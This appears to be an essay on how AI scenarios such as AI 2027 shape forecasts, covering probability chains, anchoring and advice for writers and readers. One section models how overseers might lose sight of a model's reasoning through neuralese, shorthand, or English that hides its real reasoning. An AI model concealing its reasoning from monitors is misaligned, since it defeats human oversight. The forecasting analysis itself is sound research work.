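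Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), undergraduates imagined one of the candidates winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election and came to think that candidate's victory more likely. Carroll attributed this to pictured events coming to mind more easily. Later experimenters found the same effect when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested, and it grew with repetition.

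The evidence on AI scenarios is much thinner. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal experiment in which 42 people from an online forum's chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being the US president during a crisis over a Chinese AI breakthrough, and this group tended to give higher estimates. With about 21 people in each group, the difference could easily be luck.

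A larger study suggests the effect is limited. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports a March 2024 survey in which people read that experts expected AI to threaten many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earlier dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. A date alone seems to have little effect on people's worry, but the passages were short, and a long story with characters and a plot might have more.

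### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

so a story made entirely of likely steps is itself unlikely. But steps in a story are seldom independent. In every row below, each step taken alone still has a 70% chance:

| How the steps are related | Chance that all five happen |
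|---|---|
| Independent | 17% |
| Each has a 90% chance if AI progress is fast and 50% if it is slow, and the odds of fast progress are even | 31% |
| Each has a 90% chance if the step before it happened, and 23% if it did not | 46% |
| Either all happen or none does | 70% |

Positive dependence therefore makes the whole story more probable, but it also makes the steps more likely to fail together. With the shared cause in the second row, the chance that all five steps fail is 1.6%, compared with 0.2% if they are independent. One step can also make another less likely, as when a model's skill at hacking frightens a government into slowing the companies down.

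A scenario's ending can be more likely than the full scenario, because other routes may lead to it. Suppose the five steps are independent, so that multiplying their probabilities gives a 17% chance that all of them happen. Suppose also that the ending still comes about in 30% of the futures in which at least one step fails. The ending then has a probability of 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.30, or about 42%. A critic who gives the ending only a 17% chance has left out the other routes to it.

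### The case for one detailed story

Eli Lifland and his co-writers knew that AI 2027 was improbable as a whole. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They made themselves choose a specific goal for the misaligned AIs, for instance, although Lifland recalled giving that goal only a 10% or 20% chance.

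AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the policy helps, mainly because a vague plan can hide its gaps. For example, someone who wants America to "win the race" would have to say what it would do with its lead. While writing a story about an agreement between the United States and China to pause development, the group realised that the technology for checking compliance mostly did not exist. It went back and added a crash programme to build it, and changed its own policy priorities. The group later published *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, which Lawfare presents as an example of this method.

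Failed attempts to write a scenario can also be informative. For AI 2027's hopeful ending, the group tried for some time to describe a slowdown long enough to leave a comfortable safety margin. According to Lifland, they could not make the politics seem realistic, so they settled for a pause of a few months that happens to be enough in the story.

A concrete story also gives critics and graders specific claims to dispute or check. Lifland and Kokotajlo could estimate how fast AI was progressing relative to the story only because they had put so many numbers in it. But a plain list of dated forecasts would provide the same benefit, so the check for gaps is the stronger reason to write a connected story.

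*Scenario Scrutiny* recommends asking whether every government and company in a scenario is doing what best serves its interests. This check depends on how well the writers understand the people involved. One commenter objected that it fails when leaders act on ego or whim, citing American tariffs and chip export rules. The objection is serious because AI 2027's failed predictions so far have mostly concerned politics.

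### The case against one path and one date

The group itself lists most of the drawbacks. A story has no natural place for "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell which parts the writers are sure of or which parts the ending depends on. Writers may become more confident simply because they have filled in the details. The group says the biggest risk may be anchoring too much on one scenario.

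Readers of *AI 2027* have focused most on its date. The writers considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode) for superhuman AI to arrive, but most of them thought there was less than an even chance that it would arrive so early, so their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was only about a 20% chance that events would move at least as fast. Critics objected to the title for this reason, while defenders replied that a vaguer one would have attracted less attention.

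When the writers updated their forecasts in late 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode, 2027, with new medians or with a new model's central estimate. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains why this made the change look too large. Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top human experts had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but measuring from 2027 gives three and a half. The group had added a note about the mode to the front of the scenario in November 2025, seven months after publication.

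The forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI systems that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put a probability of under 4% on the research speed-up that they now think has already happened. A reader who had dropped the whole scenario in January because its date had slipped would have had to return to it in November.

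Their chosen date also constrained the writers. Alexander admits that they kept 2027 partly because changing it "would be annoying", and Lifland confirms that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Keeping 2027 was defensible because it was still the mode. But when every chapter of a story depends on one starting number, its writers have a reason not to change it, which is close to the original meaning of anchoring.

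Choosing the most likely event at each point also leaves out shocks that are unlikely in any one month but likely over the whole scenario. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, yet a writer who always picks the more likely option would never include one. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably should have included more shocks, although critics could easily have attacked each one.

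### Several scenarios

Scenario planners write several stories about the future and ask which decisions would work in all of them. The oil company Shell uses the method for energy, and Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends it for AI, arguing that neither experts nor forecasting methods have produced reliable predictions. A related method, robust decision making, tests each candidate policy against hundreds of simulated futures to find where it fails.

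The scenarios in Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* differ in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control the most advanced systems, and each has two endings. AI 2027 also has two endings, but they share the same events until late 2027, so a reader of both gets only one date and one account of how superhuman AI comes about.

A writer who describes both a slow future and a fast one can point to one of them as correct whatever happens. In the Centre's "Plateau" scenario, models still fumble basic reasoning tasks in 2026, the year in which AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics. A reader who had given that scenario a 30% chance would have learned something from its failure, but without a probability attached, the failure doesn't count against anyone's forecast. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that analysts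 first invent and refine disaster scenarios, to find events that past experience would not suggest, and then estimate how likely and how harmful those events are.

It is harder to establish whether several scenarios improve people's judgement. In the experiments in *Visual simulation and subjective probability estimation*, which are far removed from policy, participants estimated where balls would land after falling through a machine. Those who pictured the balls falling put too much probability near the centre when the true spread was wide, while those who did not were well calibrated. Picturing more varied outcomes reduced this error. By analogy, several different stories should distort a reader's sense of the range of outcomes less than one story would, but this would need testing with actual scenarios.

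A set of scenarios can also anchor people's expectations. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects to a question that asked respondents to divide probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The slow scenario included considerable advances, so the critic worried that it led people to expect at least that much. A defender replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, which would be the slow scenario even if progress fell short of it. This explains how the question covers slower progress, but the slow scenario could still have raised respondents' expectations.

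The disagreement is limited, because the AI Futures Project also wants policies that would work in many worlds and plans to write more scenarios. A single detailed story is better for finding gaps in a plan, while a varied set is better for deciding whether to rely on it. Either way, the writer still has to supply the probabilities.

### One sentence, rewritten

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025), OpenBrain's automated researchers make several breakthroughs in March 2027. One supplements the model's written reasoning with "a higher-bandwidth thought process (neuralese recurrence and memory)".

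Today's language models work through long problems by writing text and then reading it back. Each token, a word or piece of a word, carries about 17 bits of information, whereas the vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes internally at each step holds thousands of values. "Neuralese" means passing that vector straight back into the model, which could convey more than a thousand times as much information. But people can't read vectors the way they read English. The method also makes training less efficient, and the writers thought this was why leading companies had not adopted it by April 2025.

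For the company, the function of neuralese is longer and better reasoning. For the story, what matters is that the safety team loses a way of seeing what the model is thinking, so the rewritten version uses that function. Its probabilities are rough guesses, made in December 2026 to show the form:

> There is a 15% chance by 31 March 2027, and a 40% chance by the end of that year, that people overseeing the strongest model at some leading AI company can no longer tell from its written reasoning how it reaches its answers on long tasks. If this happens by the end of 2027, there is a 35% chance that the main cause is neuralese, a 25% chance that the model writes in a shorthand people can't follow, a 25% chance that it writes ordinary English that hides its real reasoning, and a 15% chance of some other cause.

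| Part | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Function | Evaluators plant misleading hints in long tasks. The function has arrived if people who read the model's written reasoning are no better at telling whether it used a hint than people who see only its answers. |
| Mechanism | A technical description from the company, or an outside evaluator's inspection, shows whether vectors pass between steps and whether removing them makes the reasoning readable again. |
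| Date | Company records or an evaluator's report give the day when staff first used such a model, whether or not the company had released it. |

If a company keeps all this secret, as OpenBrain does, the grader should record the claim as unsettled and try again on a date fixed in advance, such as the end of 2029.

The full claim, neuralese by the end of 2027, has a probability of 0.40 × 0.35, or 14%. There is a 26% chance that overseers lose sight of the reasoning by another route by that date, and a 60% chance that they don't lose sight of it. The later chapters depend only on overseers losing sight of the reasoning, by any route, so their premise has a 40% chance. A reader who doubts neuralese in particular has less reason to dismiss the rest of the story than the original sentence suggests.

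The writers had done part of this work. In a box below the story, they name an artificial language and misleading English as alternatives that would be "functionally similar". They add that the story would be much more hopeful if AI still reasons in mostly honest English. They give no probabilities for these possibilities.

AI Futures Project's later definitions leave the mechanism open by not naming a method. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so a grader would need an observable substitute.

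### Practices for writers

- Name the function first, then give the mechanism a probability of its own. The 2001 heart panel was certain that MRI would replace the catheter, and was wrong about the scanner but partly right about the replacement.
- Say whether a date is the most likely year, the median or a fast case, and give at least one other date with its probability. Newspapers confused the mode with the median when they reported on AI 2027.
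- Give each main step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and publish the probability of the whole chain. In Istanbul, professionals asked about a cause and its effect gave the pair a higher chance than others gave the effect alone, so estimates for a whole chain and for its last step may not fit together unless somebody works out both.
- Mark the assumptions that several later events share. In the 1996 book about 2025, one assumption about stronger international institutions led to several failed forecasts.
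- Be less confident about what governments, rivals and the public will do than about the technology. The graded AI scenarios and RAND's space forecasts support this, though both samples are small.
- Before publishing, write down what will count as each event and when somebody should check. Muehlhauser found that vague wording had made many old forecasts impossible to grade.
- Include a shock or two, and explain that each stands for a whole class of unlikely events. This rests on judgement alone. The 3% example shows that shocks are likely, but no study shows that including them helps readers.

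### Practices for readers

- Write down a probability for the ending before reading the story. Afterwards, ask whether any change came from a new argument or only from having pictured the events. Carroll's experiment supports the worry, but the remedy rests on judgement alone.
- Ask in how many of a hundred futures each step happens, and check that a longer version of the story never gets a higher number than a shorter one. This follows from the Linda experiment and Gigerenzer's argument about frequencies.
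- Before multiplying the steps together, look for a common cause, and then add the other routes to the ending. This is arithmetic and needs no study to support it.
- Ask whether the conclusion would survive a different mechanism. Summerfield's missile mail and the heart-scan forecast show that people can get much of what a forecaster promised from another device.
- When a date passes, ask whether the event is late or has become less likely to happen at all. In Mullins's sample, about a third of the failed forecasts were of events that did happen, outside the allowed window.
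- Give a scenario only modest credit for early successes that people who reject its ending would also have predicted. This follows from the way probabilities update, though nobody has measured how much credit readers usually give.
- Read a scenario by someone who expects a different ending. The ball-drop experiments hint that this might help, but for AI scenarios it rests on judgement alone.
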